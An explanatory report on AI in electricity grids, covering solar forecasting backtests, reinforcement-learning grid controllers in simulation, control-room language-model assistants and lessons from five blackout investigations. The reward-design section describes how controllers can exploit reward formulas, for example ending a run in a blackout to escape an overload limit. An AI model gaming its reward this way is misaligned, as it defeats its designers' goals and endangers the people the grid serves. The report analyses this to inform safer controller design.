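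NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), a report on the completed project, gives an average error of 650 MW for the forecasting model that NESO used in 2021. Open Climate Fix's first models reduced this to 233 MW for forecasts up to two hours ahead, and a later one reached 190 MW. Both of these lower figures come from backtests, with models trained on data from 2020 and tested on data from 2021. The team ran thousands of experiments and kept the same test year for the later model, so some of the improvement may reflect choices that happened to suit 2021. Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition* claims a smaller improvement of 40 percent over NESO's previous forecasts.

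When the service ran live, some of the code broke on 29 February, and the same model gave different results on a local machine with several processors and on a cloud server with one. A backtest's accuracy score would not necessarily reveal either problem.

The financial benefit is less certain than the gain in accuracy. In backtests, the forecasts let NESO's reserve-setting tool hold almost 100 MW less reserve. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports Open Climate Fix's estimate that the service saves £30 million a year. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) puts the cost of balancing the grid at £844 million for April to June 2026. If costs continued at that rate, the saving would be less than 1 percent of the annual total, too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in weather and fuel prices.

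In the same three months, NESO's demand forecasts had an average error of 803 MW, compared with a five-year average of 636 MW. NESO attributes the increase partly to record heat in June. The error figure covers demand rather than solar output, so it is not evidence against Quartz Solar, but it shows that an operator can improve one forecast and still have larger errors overall in extreme weather.

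### Whether better accuracy prevents costly errors

Better weather data can reduce large forecast errors by more than it reduces the average error. When NESO's project added a physics-based weather ensemble to its solar forecasts, accuracy improved by 5 percent and large errors fell by up to 12 percent. When Open Climate Fix tested Google DeepMind's AI weather models on past data from an Indian state, the average error fell by 5 percent and large errors by 10 percent for forecasts one to two days ahead. This is direct evidence that an AI weather model can improve a power forecast, although the result comes from the forecast's developer and the forecast was not yet in live use.

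But a large error is not always harmful. *Learning the Weather–Grid Nexus via Weather-to-Voltage (W2V) Predictive Modeling* (Lim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a renewable plant and a 30 MW power line that serve the same customers. When the plant produces 10 MW, the line is nearly full, and a forecast that is 5 MW too low wrongly predicts a 16.7 percent overload. When the plant produces 60 MW, the same 5 MW error has no effect on the line.

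The location of an error can matter as much as its size. In *A Joint Granular Forecasting and Optimization Framework for Weather-Aware Grid Operations*, a presentation to WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, Zhao and Yue (2026) simulated strong wind on a small network meant to represent New York City. The software cut off 1.76 MW of demand when each of the three zones used its own weather, compared with 4.14 MW when all three used the same average, because the solar forecast for one zone was more accurate. This reduction of more than half comes from one simulated case on a local network, so it is weak evidence about a national grid.

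The model with the lower average error can be the worse choice for operations. In Hong and Lee's tests, one version of a model had an average error of 3.69 percent and needed 14.17 percent reserve, while PowerMamba with ordinary training had an average error of 3.95 percent but needed only 12.91 percent. In the outage study, adding ground conditions to the weather forecast raised the accuracy score by 17.5 percent one day ahead, but the improvement in crew placement was too small to distinguish from chance. The score covered every county, whereas crew placement depended only on the highest-ranked ones.

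Better average accuracy has therefore sometimes meant fewer large errors, but there is little evidence that it has meant fewer shortages. Such evidence would be hard to collect because shortages are rare and operators usually change other things at the same time as the forecast. Until it exists, an operator choosing between forecasts should replay its own most difficult days and compare the reserve, cost and unserved energy each forecast would have led to.

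## AI controllers tested in simulation and on live equipment

Even when a forecast correctly predicts that a power line will overload in an hour, someone has to choose whether to reroute the power, turn one plant down and another up, or discharge a battery. Researchers have mostly tried to automate this choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that lead to higher rewards. Trial and error on a real grid could black out a city, so the training has to take place in simulation, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out.

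### How a controller learns to run a grid

Much of this work uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that moves forward in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the output of every plant, the demand at every substation, the loading of every line as a share of its limit, and a list of lines out of service. In 2023 it could also receive the expected state of the grid over the next hour, according to *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) by Artelys, a company that competed that year. The controller picks an action and the simulator calculates the new power flows. A run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off.

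*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests designed with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, divides a controller's actions into two kinds. Topology actions open or close a line, or change how equipment connects inside a substation, so that power takes a different route. They cost almost nothing, but there are many of them. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible rearrangements, and some larger substations have more than 65,000. The other actions change the output of plants or charge and discharge batteries. There are far fewer of these, but they cost money.

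Many controllers also follow a simple rule, written by engineers, to do nothing while every line is below a threshold such as 95 percent of its limit. A good result may owe as much to this rule as to the learning. In *RL2Grid*, one common learning method kept a 14-substation grid running for 74 percent of a month without the rule and 99 percent with it. Another method improved from 7 to 86 percent.

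### How a reward can favour unsafe actions

Designers have to express "run the grid well" as a single number. *RL2Grid* adds three terms:

reward = α × survival + β × spare line capacity + η × cost

The first term is positive for every step the grid stays up, the second turns negative when lines overload, and the third penalizes spending. The designers choose the weights α, β and η. Suppose a change in plant output costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of a blackout from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the designers set the weights so that a blackout counts as a $1 million loss, the change saves only $9,000 on average, and the controller learns not to make it. If a blackout actually costs $100 million, the change would have saved $900,000 on average.

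A reward can also hide a problem in an average. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a later set of tests that can divide the grid among several controllers, used this reward for changes in plant output:

reward = 1 − average loading of the connected lines

If nine of ten equal lines are at 40 percent of their limit and the tenth is at 110 percent, the average is 47 percent and the reward is 0.53. If all ten are at 55 percent, the reward is only 0.45, even though nothing is overloaded. If the overloaded line in the first case then disconnects and its power spreads over the other nine, they rise to about 52 percent and the reward is 0.48, still higher than in the safe case. The formula does not directly penalise an overload on a single line, but a controller has some reason to avoid one because a blackout would end the run and all later reward. Controllers trained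 on this formula did fairly well.

Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem because it usually gives later rewards less weight. If the weight falls by 1 percent with each five-minute step, a shortage at 7 p.m. counts less than half as much as an equal one at 1 p.m. A controller could then learn to empty a battery too early.

Researchers have tried training controllers with a separate limit on overloads instead of relying on the reward alone. In *RL2Grid*, controllers trained with limits overloaded lines more severely than those trained without them, possibly because the limits made the task harder to learn. A controller could also stay under a limit on total overloads by letting the grid black out, which ends the run and stops the count. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, controllers trained under such a limit kept the 14-substation grid running for 4 percent of the time or less, compared with 18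 percent for a program that did nothing. They may have learned to use blackouts this way, but difficulty in training could explain the result equally well.

A simpler reward sometimes works better. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared six rewards on a 14-substation grid. The simplest gave one point for each step the grid stayed up and zero if the grid failed or the controller tried an illegal action. The controller lasted an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps with this reward, compared with 4,484 with one that combined operating costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the original layout. The researchers suggest that the extra goals conflicted with survival, but they also judged the controllers by survival, which favours a reward that measures the same thing. The simplest reward gives a controller no direct reason to save money or to keep lines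 well below their limits.

### The power network competitions

RTE began the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions in 2019. In a presentation from TU Delft, the organisers describe the aim as an assistant that recommends actions to human operators, so the contests were not meant to lead directly to an automated grid.

The 2019 competition used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the organisers judged entrants on ten secret scenarios. Entrants scored zero if the grid failed and otherwise earned points for spare line capacity. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid with 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). By 2023 they had added batteries and asked entrants to limit carbon emissions.

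The winning methods changed too. The 2019 winner combined reinforcement learning with imitation of earlier examples. The 2022 winner searched through possible sequences of actions in the simulator, as chess programs do, and the 2023 winner combined a learned controller with hand-written rules. Zetto and colleagues note that programs without reinforcement learning took several top-three places, and suggest that much of the skill may come from the search and the engineering rules.

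The highest-scoring controller did not always have the fewest blackouts. *PowRL* (2022) tested several agents from the 2020 contests. The winner of both tracks of one contest survived 10 scenarios, while the agent that had come third survived 12. The score combined operating costs with blackout losses, so a controller with lower operating costs could rank higher despite failing more often. A utility buying a controller should ask for operating costs and blackout losses separately.

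### Results from 2025 and 2026

Controllers can now run the smallest test grid almost perfectly, but they still fail often on larger ones. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested their method on grids of three sizes. On the largest, they compared it with an adapted version of the 2023 competition winner. The table gives the average share of each run that the grid survived.

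| Source | Grid | Actions | Best average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations | Topology | 98% of four weeks |
| *RL2Grid* | 14 substations | Topology | 99% of a month |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 substations | Topology | 100% of a week |
| *RL2Grid* | 36 substations, sudden line failures | Topology | 29% of a month |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 substations, planned maintenance | Topology | 88% of a week (new method) |
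| *RL2Grid* | 118 substations, sudden line failures | Topology | 28% of a month |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 substations, attacks on up to three lines at once | Topology | 36% of a week (2023 winner, adapted) |
| *MARL2GRID-TR* | 118 substations, sudden line failures | Plant output and batteries | 67% of a week |

These percentages are easy to misread because the runs differ in length. On the 36-substation grid, 29 percent of a month is more than eight days, while 88 percent of a week is about six, so the controller with the lower percentage lasted longer, and under harsher conditions. Dogoulis and Cordy also used only five test runs for each grid, so their averages are rough.

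The results for the largest grid are the most relevant to real operation. The adapted 2023 winner lasted about two and a half days there. A single controller with a view of the whole grid kept it running for 67 percent of the simulated time, compared with 29 percent for doing nothing and 34 percent for a simple rule that reconnects lines. This is an improvement, but the grid had still failed for a third of the time. *MARL2GRID-TR* gives several reasons why topology control breaks down at this size. Useful sequences of switches are very rare among so many options, and an action that relieves one area often overloads a distant line.

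Even 98 percent survival is far below what a real grid needs. If failures were spread evenly through the four weeks, about 3 percent of runs would end in a blackout, or one blackout every two and a half years. The simulated grid is under much more strain than a real one, since it fails within three days on average if the controller does nothing, so this rate is not an estimate for real equipment. The 98 percent is also an average of the best point in each of four training runs, whereas an operator would have to choose one version of the controller before knowing how well it would do.

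A learned controller can perform worse than no controller. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, an early type of learning program lasted about seven hours on average. On the largest grid in *MARL2GRID-TR*, one method survived 25 percent of the time, less than the program that did nothing. Training can also fail by chance. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), which still uses the 14-substation grid, compares ten ways of describing a grid to a controller. For one of them, two of the five training runs failed, and the reported average excludes them.

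### What the simulations leave out

**Wrong measurements.** In the 2020 competition, controllers received the complete state of the network at every step, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). A real control room has to estimate part of that state from meters that can fail or disagree. *MARL2GRID-TR* can limit each controller to its own area, which is more realistic, but this tests how controllers handle missing information, not false readings.

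In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested controllers on a changed topology by forcing a line out of service on the 14-substation grid. Plain learned controllers lasted an average of 164 out of 200 steps in normal conditions but failed within 50 steps, or about four hours, after the outage. A two-level controller with a safety filter did much better. This is a single-author preprint with 20 runs of the outage test, so it is only weak evidence of the size of the effect.

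Real grid operators plan for the loss of any single component. *RL2Grid* does not test this and uses random failures instead. Its largest grid has 186 lines, so 20 random line failures would cover at most 11 percent of the possible single-line failures and could easily miss the worst one.

**Protection and fast events.** The simulator disconnects a line after it has been overloaded for several five-minute steps. *MARL2GRID-TR* acknowledges that it omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment. In the earlier example of a plant failure, frequency could fall to 49 hertz in about four seconds, which would fit between two simulator steps. A high survival rate in the simulator therefore doesn't show that a controller's actions are safe over a few seconds.

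**Human actions.** In the simulation, the controllers respond to random faults, but no operator intervenes and no neighbouring control room makes changes. *RL2Grid* does include a rule that restores the original layout once the danger has passed, as operators tend to do. However, a fixed rule can't show what would happen if a person and a controller responded to the same overload in the same minute.

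The tests also simplify the weather by using synthetic demand and renewable output, so they do not show how a controller would respond to an AI weather model that underestimates a record heatwave. To test that, researchers would have to give the controller archived forecasts while running the simulated grid on the weather that actually occurred.

### Live equipment

Evidence from live equipment depends on how much authority the software has and who measured the result. The least risky uses only give information to staff. The German grid company Netze BW uses image recognition to read equipment labels in engineers' photographs, according to NS Energy. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private language model that the American cooperative Dairyland Power built and now offers to other utilities. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. Neither tool changes a plant's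 output, but a wrong answer could still mislead staff.

Controlling low-voltage grids would give the software more authority. The German utility Stadtwerk am See worked with research institutes on prototype AI controllers that would combine live measurements with weather data and forecasts, flatten peaks in demand, and cut solar output if a line became too heavily loaded. Such a controller would be a closed loop if no one approved each change. The project simulated this control using data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen. In an article on the project, the utility's head of grid operation calls the simulation successful, but the article gives no measured reduction in overloads on the live grid.

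A more basic obstacle for the project was that many German local grid companies know little about the state of individual lines, so they often have to install meters before they can use such a controller. Manuela Linke, who led a related research project in Konstanz, says that data quality and IT security can be bigger problems than the algorithm. A grid company would therefore learn little from a test that assumed complete measurements.

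Batteries raise a different issue, because their owners' interests can differ from the grid's needs. The Dutch reserve swings of up to 1 GW came from real companies responding to live prices, whether or not AI chose their actions. A vendor's claim that its software earns more from a battery doesn't show how the software affects the grid. Even the profit claim needs a fair comparison, such as what a simple charging schedule would have earned at the same prices.

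Software that tunes a turbine or boiler is easier to test independently, because the owner can switch it on and off. Suppose a vendor promises to cut fuel use by 1 percent, and fuel use per megawatt-hour varies by 2 percent from day to day for other reasons. If the plant alternates between days with and without the software for 64 days, the standard error of the measured saving is 0.5 percent, so a true saving of 1 percent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Comparing this year with last year would give much weaker evidence, because the fuel, the weather and the plant's condition may all have changed.

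Smaller utilities may find it hard to insist on such trials. Stewart and colleagues note that these utilities often buy finished products, lack the freedom to experiment with several, and have little power to make suppliers change them. Smaller utilities are therefore more likely to rely on the vendor's own figures.

On transmission grids, the frequency control described earlier already adjusts generators automatically, but it uses a fixed formula. The reinforcement-learning controllers in *MARL2GRID-TR* are at a much earlier stage. The researchers, several of them from RTE, state that controllers trained on their tests cannot be deployed directly on working grids. They propose testing controllers in offline simulation, then in shadow mode, where the controller runs on live data without acting, and adding safety filters before wider use.

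### Language-model assistants in control rooms

Language models are also entering control rooms, mostly to answer questions and suggest steps, but operators can carry out some of those suggestions with a single keystroke.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. Kroposki says its intended uses include running 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour. A related alarm tool, the SEA-IT prototype mentioned earlier, asks the operator to approve or reject each step. These steps range from repeating a calculation, which is harmless, to adjusting generators when frequency is falling, which changes the grid.

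Both tools currently give advice, but Kroposki's presentation lists a fully automated link between eGridGPT and the simulated grid as the next step. It also includes automation in emergencies among the functions of a future control room. The presentation gives no accuracy figures for either tool, but Kroposki asks how engineers can validate AI performance and offers the laboratory's own test facility for this.

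EPRI, a research institute funded largely by the power industry, has a tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms and grid data. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows that the tool now also suggests basic actions, though it does not operate equipment. EPRI claims that keeping the operational data separate from the language model "eliminates" hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. The presentation contains no test results to support this. The separation may well prevent some invented readings, but the model could still misinterpret a question or explain a correct reading wrongly. EPRI offers a public demonstration version.

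EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, does more by itself. After an engineer approves a plan, AI agents run the grid studies and write the report. The agents work on simulation files, not on the grid, but EPRI is testing them on studies of protection relays, and one planned role includes updating relay settings. If an engineer copied a wrong setting into a real relay, the error could stay hidden until the next fault.

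The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon Web Services on tools to help operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. They plan to combine language models with programmed knowledge of physics and test the result in PNNL's control-room facility, according to AZoM, a science news site. The announcement includes no results. Amazon is both the supplier and a partner in the evaluation, so someone else would still need to check a favourable result.

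The PNNL project is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the programme also funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new grid connections and support operators in real time. The tools' intended roles range from giving advice to something closer to control, so each tool needs its own assessment.

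PNNL's researchers describe their tools as support for human decisions. They also point out that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. Advice can help an operator prepare for such a change, but a tool that counters it as it happens must act without human approval. Showing that the tool answers questions well would not be evidence that it can act safely on its own.

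## What blackout investigations show about forecasts and automation

An AI system that forecasts the weather but controls no equipment carries little risk only if someone notices a bad forecast in time to do something about it. Official investigations of past power failures offer some evidence on how often people fail to do so, and why.

Five events are especially relevant: Winter Storm Elliott in the eastern United States in 2022, a heatwave in South Australia in 2017, the Texas freeze of 2021, the North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025. Investigators did not name AI as a cause of any of them, but the events are useful analogies because older forecasts, alarms and control programs did jobs that AI models may take over.

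### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought Arctic air to the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, forecast demand of about 127,000 MW for 23 December. Demand reached about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association, so the forecast was about 7 percent too low. The federal energy regulator, FERC, and the reliability body, NERC, published the main official investigation, *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* cites FERC and NERC's findings and reports that PJM's first forecast for that day, made several days ahead, was 14 percent too low. Duke Energy Carolinas, farther south, underestimated its demand by around 10 percent, according to *Winter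 Storm Elliott*, a report by the consultancy ScottMadden.

In a workshop presentation, Sotkiewicz (2023) pointed out that forecasts from 16 and 17 December already showed the cold coming. PJM seems to have had more trouble predicting how much electricity people would use in it. Its ten highest winter peaks before Elliott had all come in January or February. Demand on 23 December almost matched the tenth of these, even though it was the Friday before Christmas, when many offices and schools are closed. Any model fitted to past demand, whether a neural network or a simple regression, would have had plenty of cold January weekdays and mild Christmases to learn from, but hardly any days that combined severe cold with a holiday. AI weather models have a similar difficulty with record-breaking weather.

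These forecasts influenced what equipment was available to operate, though they did not operate any themselves. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, uses long-term forecasts to decide what to build and a seasonal forecast to guide its trading. Its real-time staff use a 10-day forecast, which influences how much power TVA buys for the next day and which plants it runs (TVA, 2023). During the storm, TVA had to disconnect customers for nearly eight hours in total, cutting up to 3,000 MW at once. Utilities across the Southeast cut more than 5,000 MW (FERC, 2023).

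Plant failures were a much larger problem than forecast errors. On the morning of 24 December, PJM had lost almost 46 GW of generation, or 23 percent of its fleet, and gas plants made up 70 percent of the loss. *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* (Energy Connects, 2023) reports that few owners had warned PJM that their plants were about to fail. The lost generation was about five times the previous day's forecast error, but PJM avoided cutting off customers. Power Magazine reports that 1,702 generating units had problems across all the affected grids, with 90.5 GW of unplanned outages at the same time.

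PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes a seasonal study, done before the storm, that found enough generation under every condition it tested, including extreme demand and a disrupted gas pipeline. Owners of 99 percent of the region's capacity had also confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. But 70.5 percent of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm had a forced outage. A recent successful start was probably better evidence of readiness than a completed checklist. A FERC commissioner noted in Utility Dive that NERC's winter assessment had rated TVA and Duke as no more than a low risk for cutting off customers.

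The forecast error may have indirectly caused some of the plant failures, although the published totals cannot show what share. Some gas plants failed because they could not get fuel over the holiday weekend, rather than because they froze. A higher demand forecast earlier in the week might have persuaded their owners to buy gas in time. It might also have led PJM to start idle plants early enough to find out which ones did not work.

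Elliott also shows why imports can fail when a region needs them most. PJM first exported power to TVA and two Duke utilities, then cut most of its exports when its own emergency began. The same storm raised demand and disabled plants in one region after another, so the regions' shortages were correlated, like the load and wind errors in the earlier reserve calculation.

### South Australia, 8 February 2017

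In South Australia, the forecast error was smaller but came at a worse time. According to WattClarity's *Initial Analysis* (2017), temperatures in Adelaide passed 41 °C and demand approached 3,100 MW, a level that the Australian market operator, AEMO, expected the state to exceed in only one year in ten. A week later, AEMO published a preliminary but detailed timeline in its *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017). The report's times are half an hour behind Adelaide's.

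At 08:00, AEMO's forecast still showed at least 536 MW of spare capacity throughout the day. Several errors and failures then used it up. At 14:00, AEMO forecast that wind farms would produce about 175 MW in the half-hour ending at 18:30. At 16:00, it raised that forecast to 200 MW, just as the wind began to drop sharply. By 18:00, output was only about 100 MW and falling, so the update had made the forecast less accurate.

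Demand was also higher than forecast. AEMO attributes this to errors in its temperature forecasts, which it made by averaging those of two companies. That afternoon a sea breeze cooled Adelaide Airport from 40.7 to 35.8 °C within an hour, but the temperature then climbed back above 40 °C. AEMO's demand models used recent airport readings as well as forecasts, so the brief cooling may have lowered the demand forecast, though AEMO does not say that it did.

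Meanwhile, 153 MW of generating capacity became unavailable after 16:00. Heat reduced the output of two gas units, a third unit was unavailable for about half an hour, and a communications system fault put 73 MW out of action at Port Lincoln.

The shortage first appeared on Murraylink, a power line that carries imports from Victoria. By 17:25, the flow was more than 100 MW above its safe limit of 78 MW. No customer had lost supply, but if one line in New South Wales had failed, voltage could have collapsed in western Victoria. AEMO had 30 minutes to bring the system back within its limits. It asked about an idle 165 MW turbine at the Pelican Point power station, but the owner replied that it had no gas and would need at least four hours to start the turbine. At 18:03, AEMO ordered a 100 MW cut in supply to customers.

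AEMO would have had to call for that turbine at about 14:00 to have it running by 18:00. At 14:00 its wind forecast was still about 75 MW too high, and the first low-reserve warning in its timeline came an hour later. The Australian Energy Regulator concluded that more accurate forecasts of demand and wind may have given AEMO more alternatives, such as directing Pelican Point to supply more power (AER). This is direct evidence that a forecast can cause harm even when people make the final decision. AEMO's staff had the authority to order more generation, but by the time they could see the error, no plant could start quickly enough.

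The software that carried out the order then made the outage worse. SA Power Networks, the local network company, used an automated program that disconnected about 300 MW of customer load instead of 100 MW, but showed only 86 MW. The company said its controllers raised concerns within ten minutes that the real figure was higher, according to a statement quoted in The New Daily's *SA load shedding was excessive* (2017). The regulator blamed a "system error". AEMO told the network companies to restore everyone by 18:40, and all customers had power again by 19:08.

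The software error of about 200 MW was therefore roughly twice the wind forecast error, and it accounted for two-thirds of the power that customers lost. The controllers could recognise it only because they had some indication of demand that didn't come from the program. Anyone who lets an AI controller disconnect customers would need the same independent measurement, because a controller that disconnects the wrong amount of power may also report the wrong amount.

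### Texas, February 2021

The demand forecast was a much smaller part of the problem in Texas. Demand peaked only about 3 percent above the extreme-case figure that Kroposki gives for that winter, but this understates the forecast error because operators soon began cutting off customers, which held demand down. ERCOT later estimated that demand would otherwise have reached about 77 GW, 10 GW above the extreme case. The extreme case is also a seasonal planning figure, so it does not measure how well ERCOT forecast demand the day before.

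Either error was small compared with the loss of supply. FERC and NERC staff, who also investigated the Texas freeze, found that generation outages averaged about 34 GW for more than two days. At the worst point, operators cut 20 GW of demand. Frozen equipment and fuel problems caused about three-quarters of the plant failures across Texas and its neighbours.

Backtests give conflicting results on whether AI models would have forecast the freeze better than physics-based ones, but even with a perfect temperature forecast, operators would not have known which generating units would fail. The investigators found that 81 percent of freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures above the units' stated design limits. An operator who compared an exact forecast with those limits would have expected most of these units to keep running.

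A good forecast still has some value in such a storm, because several days' warning lets owners postpone maintenance, bring in staff and secure fuel. They usually cannot insulate an entire power station or winterise the gas wells that supply it in that time. After the freeze, PJM added a question about each unit's cold-weather operating limits to its winter checklist, but this was not enough during Winter Storm Elliott. A model that forecasts shortage risk would need evidence of how each plant had performed in cold weather, as well as a forecast of the cold.

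### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 helps test the claim about forecasts because it involved software that, like a forecast, only gives people information. About 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 14:00. The software did not warn the operators that it had failed.

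Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines in the area sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators received no alarms, so they believed their system was in good condition, even when people outside the control room phoned to report problems. The task force found that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider collapse. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this but did not realise they needed to.

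The regional coordinator had a second safeguard, a program that estimated the state of the grid from meter readings every few minutes. An engineer had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. The coordinator's staff therefore lacked a reliable picture of the grid for part of the afternoon, when they might otherwise have warned FirstEnergy.

Neither program could disconnect a line, but both failures were dangerous because operators relied on the information and assumed nothing was wrong when it was missing. An AI forecast could fail similarly if its data feed stopped and it kept producing plausible numbers from old observations. Operators would find that harder to notice than an obviously wrong forecast, particularly if the weather changed slowly at first.

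### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began on a mild, sunny day with no emergency forecast. Wind and solar output were normal for the season, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. At 12:33, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate. The causes ENTSO-E (2026) lists from the panel's final report include poor voltage control, oscillations and generator disconnections, but not a weather forecast error.

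The failure depended on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy to customers. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* explains that lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise the voltage, a common problem on sunny days, when solar panels on local networks meet much of the nearby demand.

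Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW, which would raise the voltage even if it was already too high. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose for this reason.

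Generators then began to disconnect automatically to protect themselves from high voltage. The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show 355 MW disconnecting at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW more over the next two seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV and others only up to 440 kV. Some plants disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection below the required threshold or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

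Each device protected the equipment it was connected to, but together they brought down the grid. Testing one plant's protection would not have revealed this combined effect, just as testing one battery would not reveal the oscillation in the earlier example. An AI controller would share a grid with thousands of such devices, many of which, including the smallest rooftop solar systems, are largely invisible to grid operators.

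Too little automation was also a problem. Spanish operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when oscillations caused low voltage. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch on the rest. The panel recommended that operators automate this equipment. A simple controller could switch the reactors based on measured voltage, without a weather forecast or an AI model.

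Under-frequency relays worked as designed but could not stop this blackout, because the dangerous rise in voltage came first. These relays disconnect customers, which does not remove excess voltage and can make it worse. The panel's simulations showed that greater inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid, although it would slow the fall in frequency calculated earlier. Operators who rely on an automatic defence therefore need to know which kinds of failure its designers considered.

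Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that it scheduled plants that day, as usual, on the assumption that they all met the technical requirements. It blames conventional generators for failing to absorb enough reactive power. Red Eléctrica has an interest in that conclusion, but the panel also found that several large generators had reached their reference value less than 75 percent of the time. The panel criticised the regulations too, for setting no clear standard for how quickly generators should respond and no financial penalty for failing to comply.

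In the Iberian case, the panel found that rapid changes in plants' output could shift the voltage sharply, and it recommended smoothing them. AI forecasting could cause such changes if hundreds of solar plants or batteries followed the same forecast and changed their output in the same minute. This could disturb the voltage even if the forecast was exactly right, so testing the forecast's accuracy would not reveal the risk.

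### Comparing the five events

| Event | Forecast error | Software or settings error | Equipment failure | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott, 2022 | Demand about 7% too low in PJM and 10% too low at Duke Energy Carolinas | Not a main cause | Almost 46 GW of generation lost in PJM | PJM curtailed exports; southeastern utilities cut more than 5,000 MW of demand |
| South Australia, 2017 | Wind forecast 75 to 100 MW too high; demand forecast too low | Program cut about 300 MW instead of 100 MW | 153 MW of generation lost after 16:00 | AEMO ordered a cut when no plant could start in time; controllers noticed the excess within ten minutes |
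| Texas, 2021 | Extreme-case demand 2 GW below the actual peak and about 10 GW below the later estimate | Not a main cause | About 34 GW of generation unavailable on average for two days | Operators cut up to 20 GW of demand |
| North America, 2003 | Not a main cause | Alarm software failed without warning | Three lines sagged into trees | Operators did not cut demand because they did not know about the danger |
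| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Not among the listed causes | Some protection settings too sensitive | More than 2.5 GW of generation lost in 78 seconds | Measures against oscillations raised the voltage; operators had no time to connect more reactors |

Forecast errors contributed to three of the five events but were not the sole cause of any. The five were chosen for what they show about forecasts and automation, so they cannot be used to estimate how often forecast errors contribute to such events. The columns also overlap. For example, a forecast that underestimated demand may have left gas plants without fuel during Elliott. The communications fault in South Australia counts as an equipment failure here only because it disabled generators.

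Even after a long investigation, the Iberian panel could not establish why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also could not be sure of the order of many events because they happened too close together, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026). If an AI controller had acted during those seconds, investigators would have needed precisely timed records of its inputs and commands to tell whether it had helped or done harm.

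The most serious limitation of blackout investigations is that they rarely cover outages that were prevented. A program that adjusts generators every four seconds can send nearly eight million signals a year. If one of them contributes to a blackout, experts may spend a year studying it, but they don't write a similar report when the program keeps the frequency normal. Suppose automation prevents 50 outages a year and causes one. The reports would describe only the one it caused, and they would be the same if automation had prevented none.

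Human decisions have the same problem. An operator who rejects a bad forecast and starts an extra plant may prevent a shortage without anyone realising, and starting the plant may then look like an unnecessary expense. Case reports therefore cannot show whether people or programs make fewer harmful mistakes overall.

Routine records could help answer that question. The Iberian panel recommended that grid operators check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, and that companies be able to supply standard data within 24 hours of a major event. If operators also recorded every automatic action and human override, including those on uneventful days, researchers could compare how often each helped and how often each did harm.

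## Tampering with forecasts, and AI agents that exceed their permissions

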